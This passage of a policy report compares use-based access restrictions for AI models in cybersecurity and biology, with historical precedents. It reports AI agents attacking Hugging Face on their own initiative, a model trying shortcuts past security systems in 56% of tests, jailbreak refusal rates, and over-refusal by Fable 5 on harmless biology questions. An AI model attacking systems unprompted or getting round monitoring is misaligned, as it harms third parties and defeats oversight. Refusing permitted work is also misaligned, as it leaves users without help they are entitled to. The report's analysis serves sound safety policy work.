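Microsoft's restriction has lasted much longer. On 21 June 2022, in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, Microsoft announced that new customers would have to apply for access to its facial recognition cloud services. Existing customers had a year to get approval or lose access. The policy, called Limited Access, also covers speaker recognition and custom neural voice, which synthesises speech in a particular person's voice.

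Microsoft restricted some functions of its face-analysis software and left others open. Any customer can still use it to find a face in a picture, or to check whether the face is blurred or has glasses on, because that does not reveal who the person is. Matching the face to a name requires approval. Microsoft also ended general sale of functions that claimed to infer a person's emotions, gender or age. It doubted that software could read emotions reliably across different populations and worried that customers would use the results to discriminate. It kept these functions for controlled accessibility work, such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

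An applicant for Microsoft's face recognition service chooses a use from a list on the registration form, and approval covers that use alone. Applicants can suggest uses that are not on the list. Microsoft says that a decision normally takes five to ten business days, and it rejects forms sent from personal email addresses. Only "managed" customers, who work directly with a Microsoft account team, are eligible. This condition screens customers by who they are, and it is not especially relevant, since having an account team is better evidence of a large contract than of how a customer will use face recognition. Microsoft also bars any use by or for police departments in the United States.

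Microsoft still restricted its face service in June 2026, describing it as available only to managed customers and partners. According to Microsoft's *Limited Access*, custom voice is also still limited to the uses that Microsoft approves at registration.

Other parts of the policy have loosened. In July 2025 Microsoft still listed OpenAI's models on its cloud as a restricted service. By June 2026 it let all its cloud customers use most of the models it sells without registering, and required an application mainly from those who wanted to change the safety filters. That month it also began letting customers use a self-service tool to make custom photo avatars, which animate a picture of a person. Previously only a few partners could make them.

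Microsoft opened up general-purpose models but kept restricting face recognition, a far older and less capable technology. It restricts face recognition because of concerns about surveillance and discrimination, which do not go away as the technology becomes familiar. It is hard to say what the policy has prevented, because a customer Microsoft turns down can buy face recognition from another company.

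### AlphaFold 3: a biological model with commercial terms

AlphaFold 3 is a Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules. Google DeepMind had supplied the code for AlphaFold 2 in 2021, but it did not do so for AlphaFold 3 when *Nature* published the work in May 2024. Instead, scientists could submit a molecule to a website and receive a prediction. IndiaAI (2024) reported that the site limited the number and types of predictions. In particular, scientists could not use it to predict how a protein would behave in the presence of a potential drug.

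More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter protesting that nobody could test or reproduce the published AlphaFold 3 results without the code, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*.

On 11 November 2024, six months after the launch, Google DeepMind released the code for download and offered the weights on request. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told colleagues that applicants had to fill in a form and wait two or three days. The terms allow only non-commercial use by, or on behalf of, non-commercial organisations such as universities, research institutes and government bodies, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use*. By then others had begun producing alternatives. The bioinformatics site CBIRT lists versions from Baidu and ByteDance, Chai-1 from Chai Discovery, and an unrestricted but less capable one from Ligo Biosciences.

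People sometimes cite AlphaFold 3 as a biosecurity precedent, but the evidence for that is thin. ASBMB's opinion piece *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* notes that *Nature*'s editor-in-chief appeared to give biosecurity as a reason for publishing without the code, but that DeepMind never expressly did. DeepMind said only that it had consulted 50 experts about the capabilities and risks of its models. The terms look commercial. They exclude a company developing a medicine but admit a university scientist, whatever that scientist intends to do. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also owns Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery business that had an obvious interest in keeping drug predictions from competitors. AlphaFold 3 is therefore an example of a use-based restriction that sorts users by whether they compete with the developer, and we can learn little from it about restrictions based on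 risk.

### Select agents: a regime with a measured cost

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the US government considers a severe threat to public health or agriculture, such as the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. In 1996 Congress ordered a list of them and rules for transferring them between laboratories, as *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* recounts. After someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail in 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act limited who could access select agents. A 2002 law led to the present rules on possessing, using and transferring them.

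The government checks the three things an AI company would like to know: who is doing the research, where, and what it involves. It vets individuals through an FBI security check, and it registers and inspects laboratories. Each registration specifies the agents and the planned research, and some experiments, such as making a pathogen resistant to a useful drug, need separate approval. Unlike an AI company's terms of service, these rules carry criminal penalties and apply to every laboratory in the country.

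Scientists soon worried about the side effects. *Pathogen Security*, a review of the rules, cites a warning by Casadevall and Relman that the rules might hinder research on countermeasures and so leave society more vulnerable. Security researchers now have the same worry about AI models, that restricting them may slow defenders down more than attackers.

Dias and colleagues tested it in a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States*. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola published before and after the laws and traced their co-authorships. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that is not a select agent.

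The field grew on most measures. After 2002, more papers appeared each year, more scientists wrote them, and more institutions worked together. Research did not become concentrated in a few privileged laboratories, although some people had expected it to. But authors left the field and were replaced faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. Each paper also cost roughly two to five times as much in US research funding.

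The rules probably don't account for all of that increase. Congress spent heavily on biodefence after 2001, and a sudden surge of funding usually buys less per dollar than the money before it. Some of the new money went on secure buildings, or on vaccines and drugs whose developers may publish little. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes how government agencies also added stricter requirements of their own, beyond those in the laws. The study covered only two pathogens and one comparison organism, too few to separate these causes. It also measured only costs, not how many attacks the rules had prevented, which would be extremely difficult to estimate when attacks are so rare.

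The figure doesn't transfer directly to AI models either, because much of the expense of select agent work comes from guarding physical material. A company that vets users of a hosted model doesn't need locked freezers or inspected buildings. The growth in research is also a doubtful guide, because the government that imposed the costs paid for them, and a volunteer who maintains free software has no such sponsor.

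*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that, for viruses, the regime's rules cover synthetic genetic material only when it amounts to a whole genome. Shorter dangerous sequences fall outside them, much as a question split into parts can get past a classifier.

### Why the early restrictions ended

OpenAI and Google DeepMind lifted or loosened their restrictions on GPT-2, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 3 within two and a half years. In each case the developer stood to gain revenue, scientific credit or an end to the complaints. With GPT-2 and AlphaFold 3, rivals had also begun to offer something similar. When a company restricts a general capability on its own, the restriction becomes harder to justify each time a competitor catches up. The select agent rules have not faced that pressure because they bind all American laboratories. Microsoft's face recognition policy has survived even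 though it does not bind competitors, perhaps because Microsoft objects to particular uses and can give up those sales without losing much revenue.

Concern about the models of 2026 rests on direct tests, such as the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, whereas in 2019 OpenAI was mostly forecasting what people might do with GPT-2's convincing text. GPT-2 still gives some support to the view that the 2026 restrictions will also look unnecessary in a few years. The model now seems weak, and in 2022 OpenAI admitted that it had misjudged which kinds of misuse would be common. AlphaFold 3 is poor evidence either way, since safety may not have been the reason for restricting it.

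Defenders of the early restrictions can also reply that a precaution looks needless when it works. If OpenAI had published the full GPT-2 in February 2019, somebody might have used it for propaganda before anyone knew how to respond. The review process itself may partly explain OpenAI's high approval rate for GPT-3 applications. OpenAI told developers in its guidelines which uses it almost always approved and which it did not allow, so people planning forbidden uses had good reason not to apply.

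This reply is sound in principle, but it could defend any restriction that no disaster follows, including a pointless one. It needs evidence of what happens without the restriction, and for GPT-2 there is a little. The 774-million-parameter version was almost as convincing as the full model, and it was public for more than two months without OpenAI finding clear misuse. The full model has been public ever since and never became a major tool of propaganda. The last few months of withholding GPT-2 therefore probably achieved little beyond the practice that Clark wanted.

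OpenAI's 2019 warning was right about how language models would be misused, though wrong about GPT-2 itself. Six years later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) included several covert influence operations and a scam among its case studies. The evidence for GPT-3 is weaker, because an approval rate looks the same whether the review deterred bad applications or there were few to deter. Counts of the applications that OpenAI refused, or approved only after changes, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

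The early cases also differ in whether the developer could restore restrictions after lifting them. OpenAI dropped its review of GPT-3 applications in 2022 and was able to require approval for sensitive uses again in 2026 because its models had stayed on its own servers. It could not have restricted GPT-2 again after November 2019, when it published the full model's weights.

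## How access by use works in cybersecurity

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is the closest current equivalent to OpenAI's old review of GPT-3 applications, though its applicants already have a working model and want Anthropic to lift some of the safeguards. The safeguards on the public models block most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Customers without approval can still review their own code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts.

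The programme took its present form on 6 October 2026. Anthropic had run two schemes side by side for the previous six months, as Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported. Project Glasswing gave access to Mythos to organisations that secure critical software, while an earlier Cyber Verification Program reduced the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models. The earlier programme was free and had only one level of access, whereas the new version separates different kinds of security work. Anthropic told one successful applicant to the earlier programme in a September email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), that it would stop blocking basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work, all at once.

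### Three tiers with the same models

Every tier includes the current Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. An organisation that moves up a tier gets fewer blocks, but no stronger model.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, ranking and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, imitating known attackers, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
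| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Broadly, Defense Access is for analysing attacks and Red Team Access is for carrying them out with permission. A hospital's security team with Defense Access can analyse malware or check that a reported flaw is real, but it needs Red Team Access to develop exploits. The boundary is unclear because confirming a flaw often means writing enough of an exploit to trigger it. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked from work their tier allows.

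Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and the networks banks use to transfer money. Anthropic considers Defense Access right for most infrastructure operators. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each new applicant for Specialized Access. But Anthropic explained in October that members of Project Glasswing move into this tier without a new review for current models. Anthropic chose these members because they secure critical software, so some may hold the most permissive access without having shown that they need it.

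Some activities remain off limits in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with stated malicious intent

This list applies even when the system's owner gives permission. A bank might want to know whether its website can survive a flood of traffic, but a firm it hires to test this can't use Claude to generate the traffic.

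Higher tiers also have stricter security requirements. Organisations with Defense Access must use multi-factor authentication, so that a password alone does not open the account. They must also replace their API keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves, at least every seven days, because anyone who copies a key can use the account. From 15 December 2026, these organisations will need a login method that a fake website can't capture, and Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys. Red Team Access already requires the stronger login, along with company email accounts, devices under the organisation's control, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and centrally managed devices with malware protection. Anthropic relies on applicants to attest that they have these controls. It can verify some controls, and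 a workspace with the wrong key settings stays inactive, but an applicant could lie about background checks.

### A small firm applies

A hypothetical penetration-testing firm has nine employees, five of them testers, and no industry accreditation. It wants to use Mythos to test the networks of its clients, a group of hospitals and two small banks.

Anthropic accepts Red Team applications only from organisations on its Enterprise plan or its developer platform, Claude Console. The firm first opens a Console account and sets up billing. An administrator then submits one application for everyone at the firm. If she registers as an individual by mistake, she can get Defense Access at most. She can't edit or cancel the application after submitting it.

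Anthropic then checks that the firm and the administrator are real. She gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number, shows a physical passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie. She also describes the firm's security work and how it will use Claude.

For Red Team Access, the firm must also prove that it does this work for a living. Without an accreditation, it has to provide the registration, public service information, certified testers and recent client evidence described earlier. It could instead provide a single recent credit in its own name from the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently, such as an entry in a certification directory, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. A complete set of documents does not guarantee approval.

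Anthropic also considers factors that the firm can do little about. It looks at the applicant's legal environment, including the risk that somebody could compel the applicant to hand over its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it thinks they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or put them to other uses. Customers such as hospitals and small banks should raise no such concern. The firm would find it harder to get access if it worked mostly for police forces, even with the same five testers and certificates.

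If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it should get it quickly and can use it while Anthropic considers the rest of the request. The Red Team decision may take longer than the two-week target because demand is high. In October, Anthropic aimed to send a decision or a request for more information within seven business days. If Anthropic refuses, the firm can apply again after a week, preferably with better evidence.

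### Whose systems

Even if Anthropic approves the firm for Red Team Access, the firm still can't test the hospitals. By default, approval covers only internal use, meaning the organisation's own systems and independent bug hunting. Work for customers is external use, which requires a separate application that the firm can file only after Anthropic approves it for internal use.

This is about as clear as a written use-based rule gets. One of the testers could use Mythos to attack the firm's own web server and be within the rules. If he used it to attack a hospital's server, he would break them, even with the hospital's written consent. The user, the computer and the price the firm pays would be the same, and only the owner of the target would differ. Anthropic treats unapproved work for customers as grounds for removal from the programme.

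Anthropic sorts external use by how much access the customer has to the model. If the firm's staff run the model and hand over only finished work, the use is a managed service. A scanner or other tool that customers use without directing the model or seeing its raw output is a constrained product, and any other tool for customers is an unconstrained one.

The invented firm runs a managed service. It explains how the service works, who operates the model and what clients receive. It also names a security contact and a company officer who signs off, and agrees to an extra contract. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. Anthropic accepts constrained products only with Defense Access and with data retention switched on.

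Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains why products need their own approval. The risk is highest when users have direct access to the model, because a malicious user can try to steer it. Someone who can only receive a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do so. For example, users of a tool that returns only suggested patches have no way to ask for an exploit.

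Anthropic applies this reasoning to its own products. Since August, companies on its Enterprise plan have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through a tool called Claude Security. The tool returns a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix, but doesn't give those companies access to Mythos anywhere else. Because the product itself limits how customers can use the model, Anthropic has less need to vet each customer's staff. This approach protects less well when the output is itself sensitive. Anthropic intends the scans for code that customers own, but someone who submitted another company's code would get a list of its weak points.

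The rules for managed services also have a gap. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone has authorised each test in advance, but its evidence lists for testing firms omit this confirmation. The general usage policy forbids unauthorised testing, and in October Anthropic defined managed services as work on systems that the customer owns or operates. However, Anthropic approves a service rather than each client, so a firm can presumably take on a new client without telling Anthropic. Anthropic then depends on the firm to have a valid contract and enter the right addresses.

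### Switching access on, and losing it

Once the firm is approved, its administrator has to turn the access on. She creates a separate workspace in Claude Console, adds the testers and assigns the programme to it. She may add only people on the team named in the application, and every administrator counts towards the limit of 75. If an organisation exceeds that number, all its workspaces lose the access until it is back within the limit. A nine-person firm won't reach the limit, but a consultancy with 300 testers would have to choose which of them get the access.

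Anthropic advises organisations to treat each tier like any other privileged access. In the hypothetical firm, the five testers would get Red Team Access, a developer who sometimes looks at security alerts might get Defense Access, and the bookkeeper would get nothing.

Anthropic then monitors how members use the models. Automated systems flag suspicious activity and, by default, people review the flags, which is why members must let Anthropic keep their data. Organisations that already have an exemption for Mythos or Fable can avoid this requirement, but only for internal use. The invented firm wants to work for clients, so it could not rely on an exemption even if it had one. Its hospital clients may want to know that details of their networks will be stored on Anthropic's servers, for 30 days by default.

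If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it may review, narrow or withdraw access at any time and at its sole discretion. It could, for example, stop a firm from using the model for exploit development but still let it analyse malware. Anthropic tells refused applicants how to reapply, but its programme rules describe no appeal for members who lose access.

### OpenAI's route from identity checks to Daybreak

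OpenAI started earlier and from a different principle, launching Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 as a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Individuals who verified their identity met fewer obstacles in security work, while a limited set of organisations could ask for more permissive models. The pilot still prohibited data theft, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing.

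In April OpenAI opened the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams and added further tiers. Members of the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could also analyse compiled software without its source code, a common task in studying malware. OpenAI wrote that it did not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective criteria and increasingly automatic checks. Yet it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, which it still had to select itself.

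In August, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red replaced the three levels from May, described earlier. The two differ in how they reduce refusals. A request to an OpenAI model first passes through safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers, and then reaches the model, which OpenAI has trained to refuse some requests. Blue removes the outside safeguards for approved users but doesn't change the model. It therefore barely raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate on the hardest requests, nearly all of which the model itself refused.

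Red access gives users a different model. The first version of that model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3% of those requests, far fewer than GPT-5.6-Cyber, and security researchers complained that it still refused too many. OpenAI illustrated the change with a request for a tool that gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access both refused, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Red teams want tools like this to imitate the criminals who steal accounts with them.

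OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at some tasks. It beats GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests turning known flaws into working exploits. It does worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports. Blue may therefore be better for much ordinary defensive work, and it is easier to get.

OpenAI requires members to do only authorised work but leaves much of the detail to them. It recommends that they specify which systems and actions are authorised, enforce those limits with permission settings, and keep the models away from sensitive systems and the open internet. These settings can stop the model from connecting to an address outside a firm's contract, but a careless firm may write down its limits without enforcing them.

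OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme for firms that serve customers. Partners may use Daybreak models in security products, managed services and consulting work. They don't pass their access to the models on to customers, much as in Anthropic's rules, and they agree the limits of each job with the customer. Partners range from Accenture and IBM to specialists such as SpecterOps. By 3 September they had announced more than 35 products and services, so OpenAI was some way ahead of Anthropic in opening its strongest models to outside products.

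### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that links a model's dangerous abilities to the precautions OpenAI must take.

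OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical for cybersecurity. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human intervention. The second is that, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

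Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In expert-led tests, it took over a computer through a hardened browser when the browser opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

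These attacks were on real software, and they mostly support the condition about exploits. But they cover only a few systems, and the threshold requires "many", so OpenAI had to use some judgement. It chose the more cautious option, since a Critical rating requires stronger safeguards both during development and before release.

OpenAI released Astra to the public despite the rating. It delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, but restricted only advanced cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers could use Astra for such work at first. Members of Daybreak Blue were to follow. Existing approval did not immediately extend to Astra, so a firm with Red access could keep using GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had rated one level lower,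 but had to wait for Astra's strongest functions like almost everyone else.

For the general public, the restriction depends on how well the safeguards hold. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on its classifiers and account monitoring to catch requests the model does not refuse. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it wanted in the long run, including for defenders.

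OpenAI also had to guard against Astra attacking something on its own initiative, as its agents had done to Hugging Face in July. Vetting users doesn't address this risk, because an approved tester with an honest purpose could still set off an attack without asking for one. OpenAI tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated tasks that offered shortcuts through the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to take them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra can also stop a task that looks unauthorised.

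### Google's Fairwind Program

Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September, a day after OpenAI's announcement about Astra. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes it as a limited access programme for governments, Google Cloud customers and cybersecurity partners. Google gives priority to national cyber authorities, operators of essential services such as hospitals and power companies, and technology firms whose software many others depend on.

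Members got Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model specialised in finding and repairing flaws, and CodeMender, an agent that writes and checks the repairs. Google advertises the combination as much cheaper to run than the largest frontier models. Other Cloud customers can also use CodeMender, but with Google's public models.

Google DeepMind restricts members to dual-use tasks for defence and academic research, such as authorised threat simulation, reverse engineering and malware analysis. Only an organisation's internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams may use the model, and the organisation must track which employees use it and how. It may not share, redistribute or sell access. Before admitting an organisation, Google checks its security history and its record of ethical operations. This check makes sense because an applicant can invent a purpose much more easily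 than a history, but it puts new organisations at a disadvantage.

Google publishes much less about its procedure than Anthropic does. Applicants contact the team that manages their Google Cloud account, and Google promises to answer eligible partners as soon as it can. Google does not list the required documents or set out tiers with different permissions. The invented testing firm could not tell from Google's rules whether its work for hospitals would count as authorised threat simulation or as selling access. The firm is also not among the organisations Google wants to reach first, though its hospital clients are.

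### Where the companies differ

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published size | About 200 organisations with Mythos (June) | Thousands of people in 2,000 organisations and workspaces (September) | More than 650 partners (September) |
| Individuals | Defense Access only | Daybreak Blue only | No route described |
| What approval changes | Safeguards on the same models | Safeguards in Blue, a separately trained model in Red | Access to a specialised model |
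| Work for customers | Separate approval for each service or product | Partner programme | No sharing or selling of access |

OpenAI's figure is the largest, but these figures measure different things. Anthropic's June figure, from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), excludes customers who had reduced safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet, and it predates the October expansion. OpenAI's figure, from its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), combines Blue and Red, and an organisation may have several workspaces. It is also unclear how many of Google's partners use the model regularly. OpenAI probably admits the most users, since in April it was already planning for thousands of individuals, but the published figures don't show how many people hold the most permissive access at any of the three companies.

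In August, OpenAI offered both Blue and Red to approved individuals, but in September it described Red as a service for approved organisations. It now limits individuals to its lower tier, as Anthropic does.

The companies also differ in how they treat defence and law enforcement customers. OpenAI lists such organisations among its Daybreak users, while Anthropic takes extra care with firms that mainly serve them. There are reasons for both approaches. These organisations have dangerous adversaries and need good defences, but many of them also break into other people's systems as part of their job, and a model approved for defensive work would help them do that too.

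None of the three companies appears to have published how many organisations have applied, how many it has turned down, or how many members it has removed. The only hint about demand is Anthropic's remark that Red Team reviews are running late. Anthropic's published rules are detailed, but outsiders can't tell from them whether it rejects one applicant in 20 or most of them. The number of removals would be even more informative, because it would give some idea of how often approved users break the rules and whether the monitoring catches them.

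## How access by use works in biology

In biology, OpenAI gives access only to organisations and university laboratories. It forbids them to build the kind of customer-facing products that it allows its cybersecurity partners to sell. Its main programme covers GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life sciences research. Scientists use them to review papers, analyse genetic data, look for promising drug targets and work out why an experiment failed.

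OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 as a research preview for enterprise customers in the United States. On 11 September it ended the preview and opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. Published prices took effect on 5 October. OpenAI later made a newer model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, available to a limited set of approved organisations.

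The version of GPT-Rosalind built on GPT-5.5 scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.5 itself on OpenAI's tests of medicinal chemistry (27.5% against 25.1%) and genomics (21.6% against 20.4%). The gap was wider (63.2% against 55.8%) on a test based on real laboratory protocols, where the models had to link changes in a procedure to its results. Practical help with laboratory work is valuable to drug companies, but also to anyone trying to make a weapon without much laboratory experience.

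### What OpenAI asks of an institution

OpenAI's *Request access* form for the preview sets out three principles for admission:

- Beneficial use: the organisation does legitimate research with a clear public benefit, such as improving public health or strengthening defences against biological attack.
- Governance and safety oversight: it has ways to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who answers for safety.
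- Controlled access and security: it gives access only to people with a defined and approved need, withdraws it promptly, and protects their accounts.

OpenAI kept the same three conditions when it expanded the programme worldwide. Beneficial use concerns what the model is for, while the other two concern whether the institution can control its own staff, which OpenAI can't do from outside. Beneficial use requires more than harmlessness. A cosmetics company, for example, might do legitimate, safe research on skin and still struggle to show a clear public benefit.

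Applicants describe their research and how they intend to use the model, and certify that the information is accurate. During the preview, the person applying also had to pass a government ID check and supply basic business details. OpenAI could compare the description with what a university or an established drug company has published, but it would have much less to compare it with if the applicant were a biotech firm founded last year.

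After OpenAI approves an organisation to use GPT-Rosalind, the organisation's administrators control which employees get access. Suppose a drug company with 5,000 employees wants the model for 40 computational biologists. OpenAI's approval determines which of the company's workspaces and products can use the model. The API needs separate approval, and approval for one Rosalind model does not automatically cover another. In ChatGPT, the company creates a role that gives the 40 biologists access and leaves the model switched off for everyone else. OpenAI warns that a user denied a permission in one role can still get it through another, so a careless administrator could give access to someone with no approved need.

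The company may build internal research tools on the API, but it may not offer the model to outsiders through a product, an API, an agent or a service. In cybersecurity, Anthropic and OpenAI accept some products that return a patch or a report to the customer. This is harder to do safely in biology, because a protein design or a solution to a laboratory problem may itself be sensitive.

Anthropic has already faced the problem this ban guards against. Tom's Guide reported in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* that the company found requests reaching Claude through a platform that served many life sciences researchers, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. The researchers had tried to disguise the purpose of their work. When scientists use a model through a platform, the AI company may know which platform sent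 a request but not which scientist made it.

### Discovery and Research

OpenAI divides GPT-Rosalind into two access tiers:

| | Rosalind Discovery | Rosalind Research |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Everyday science, such as reviewing literature, analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments | Frontier biological work |
| Models | The existing Rosalind 5.5 model | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and GPT-6 Rosalind Research |
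| Safeguards | A set specific to Discovery | A separate set |
| Monitoring | Stricter | Less strict |

An organisation with Discovery access needs a further review to get Research access. Even organisations with Research access don't get GPT-6 Rosalind Research automatically. In enterprise workspaces, the model is switched off for the first two weeks so that administrators can decide who should have it.

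OpenAI monitors the lower tier more strictly, probably because Research members have passed a more demanding review and their ordinary work would constantly trigger a strict monitor. As a result, OpenAI relies most on its initial judgement of an institution in the tier where a mistake could do the most damage.

Laboratories at US universities without an OpenAI enterprise agreement can apply for access through the Rosalind Academic Plan. The principal investigator, the scientist who runs the laboratory, applies. Approval covers only that laboratory, not others that use the same university's email addresses. The plan excludes the API, and enterprise data protections do not automatically apply. If the university has an enterprise agreement, the laboratory has to go through its administrators.

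Scientists who don't need GPT-Rosalind can ask for fewer restrictions on OpenAI's ordinary models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Approved uses may include vaccine development, supervised teaching and due diligence by investors. Customers must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI may suspend them at its sole discretion without a refund. OpenAI also runs the *Life Science Research Special Access Program* for selected institutions that already have service agreements. Members get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons.

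### Anthropic's route, from blocking almost everything to vetting scientists

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and sent almost all biology requests to the fallback model. Building more precise safeguards first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. One user joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made", according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, and others found that harmless questions stopped a session mid-task.

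On 7 August Anthropic loosened these safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and spelled out many harmless uses. Anthropic consulted internal and outside experts, produced new training data from the rules, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

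That number is good news for users, but it measures only how often the classifier triggers, not how many dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no rate in the announcement.

After the change, a patient could ask Fable 5 what a blood test meant, and a doctor could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so professional biologists and drug developers could not use Fable 5 for much of their work. Better rules can help a classifier distinguish a patient's question from a drug chemist's, because the two read differently, but not an honest chemist from a dishonest one who sends the same request.

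Anthropic had begun making exceptions for some scientists by then. In July it told applicants for its rare disease grants that projects likely to run into the biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions". In August it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted seats, but biologists and chemists could use only its Opus-class models. It announced at the same time that it had enrolled the first participants in a Mythos access programme, which it was setting up with the US government.

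This became the Life Sciences Verification Program. R&D World reported that it was open by invitation to selected US organisations in early September. Life scientists can now apply, and the programme covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow professional research and development. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that all other safeguards stay in place, so a vaccine researcher gets no extra help with hacking. Anthropic lets eligible members of the cybersecurity programme keep an existing exemption from the data-retention rules for now, but does not offer this to life scientists.

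Access matters a great deal to people who design drugs. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had designed proteins to bind to 12 targets. Two outside organisations had tested the designs, and nearly half worked, compared with a typical success rate of 10% to 15% in the field.

Restricting Mythos alone would not be enough, however. On a later protein-design test, Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 82.6%, which was better than Mythos 5.1, while Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%. Opus therefore needs its own biology safeguards, and falling back to an Opus model offers less protection as those models improve. For now, the fallback for biology is still the older Opus 5.

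### Why a biological purpose is harder to check

A penetration tester can produce a contract signed by a network's owner, but a biologist can't get equivalent permission because nobody can sign on behalf of everyone who might catch a virus. The nearest equivalent is approval from a biosafety committee, which reviews risky experiments at a research institution. But the committee mainly judges whether the staff can do the work safely, so its approval is weaker evidence of how someone will later use the results. US laboratories also need government approval under the select agent rules to work with the most dangerous pathogens, but much protein design falls outside those rules.

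Legitimate biological research can look alarming. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues for checking users instead of content, such as a model's output, because nobody can yet reliably predict from a biological design what it will do.

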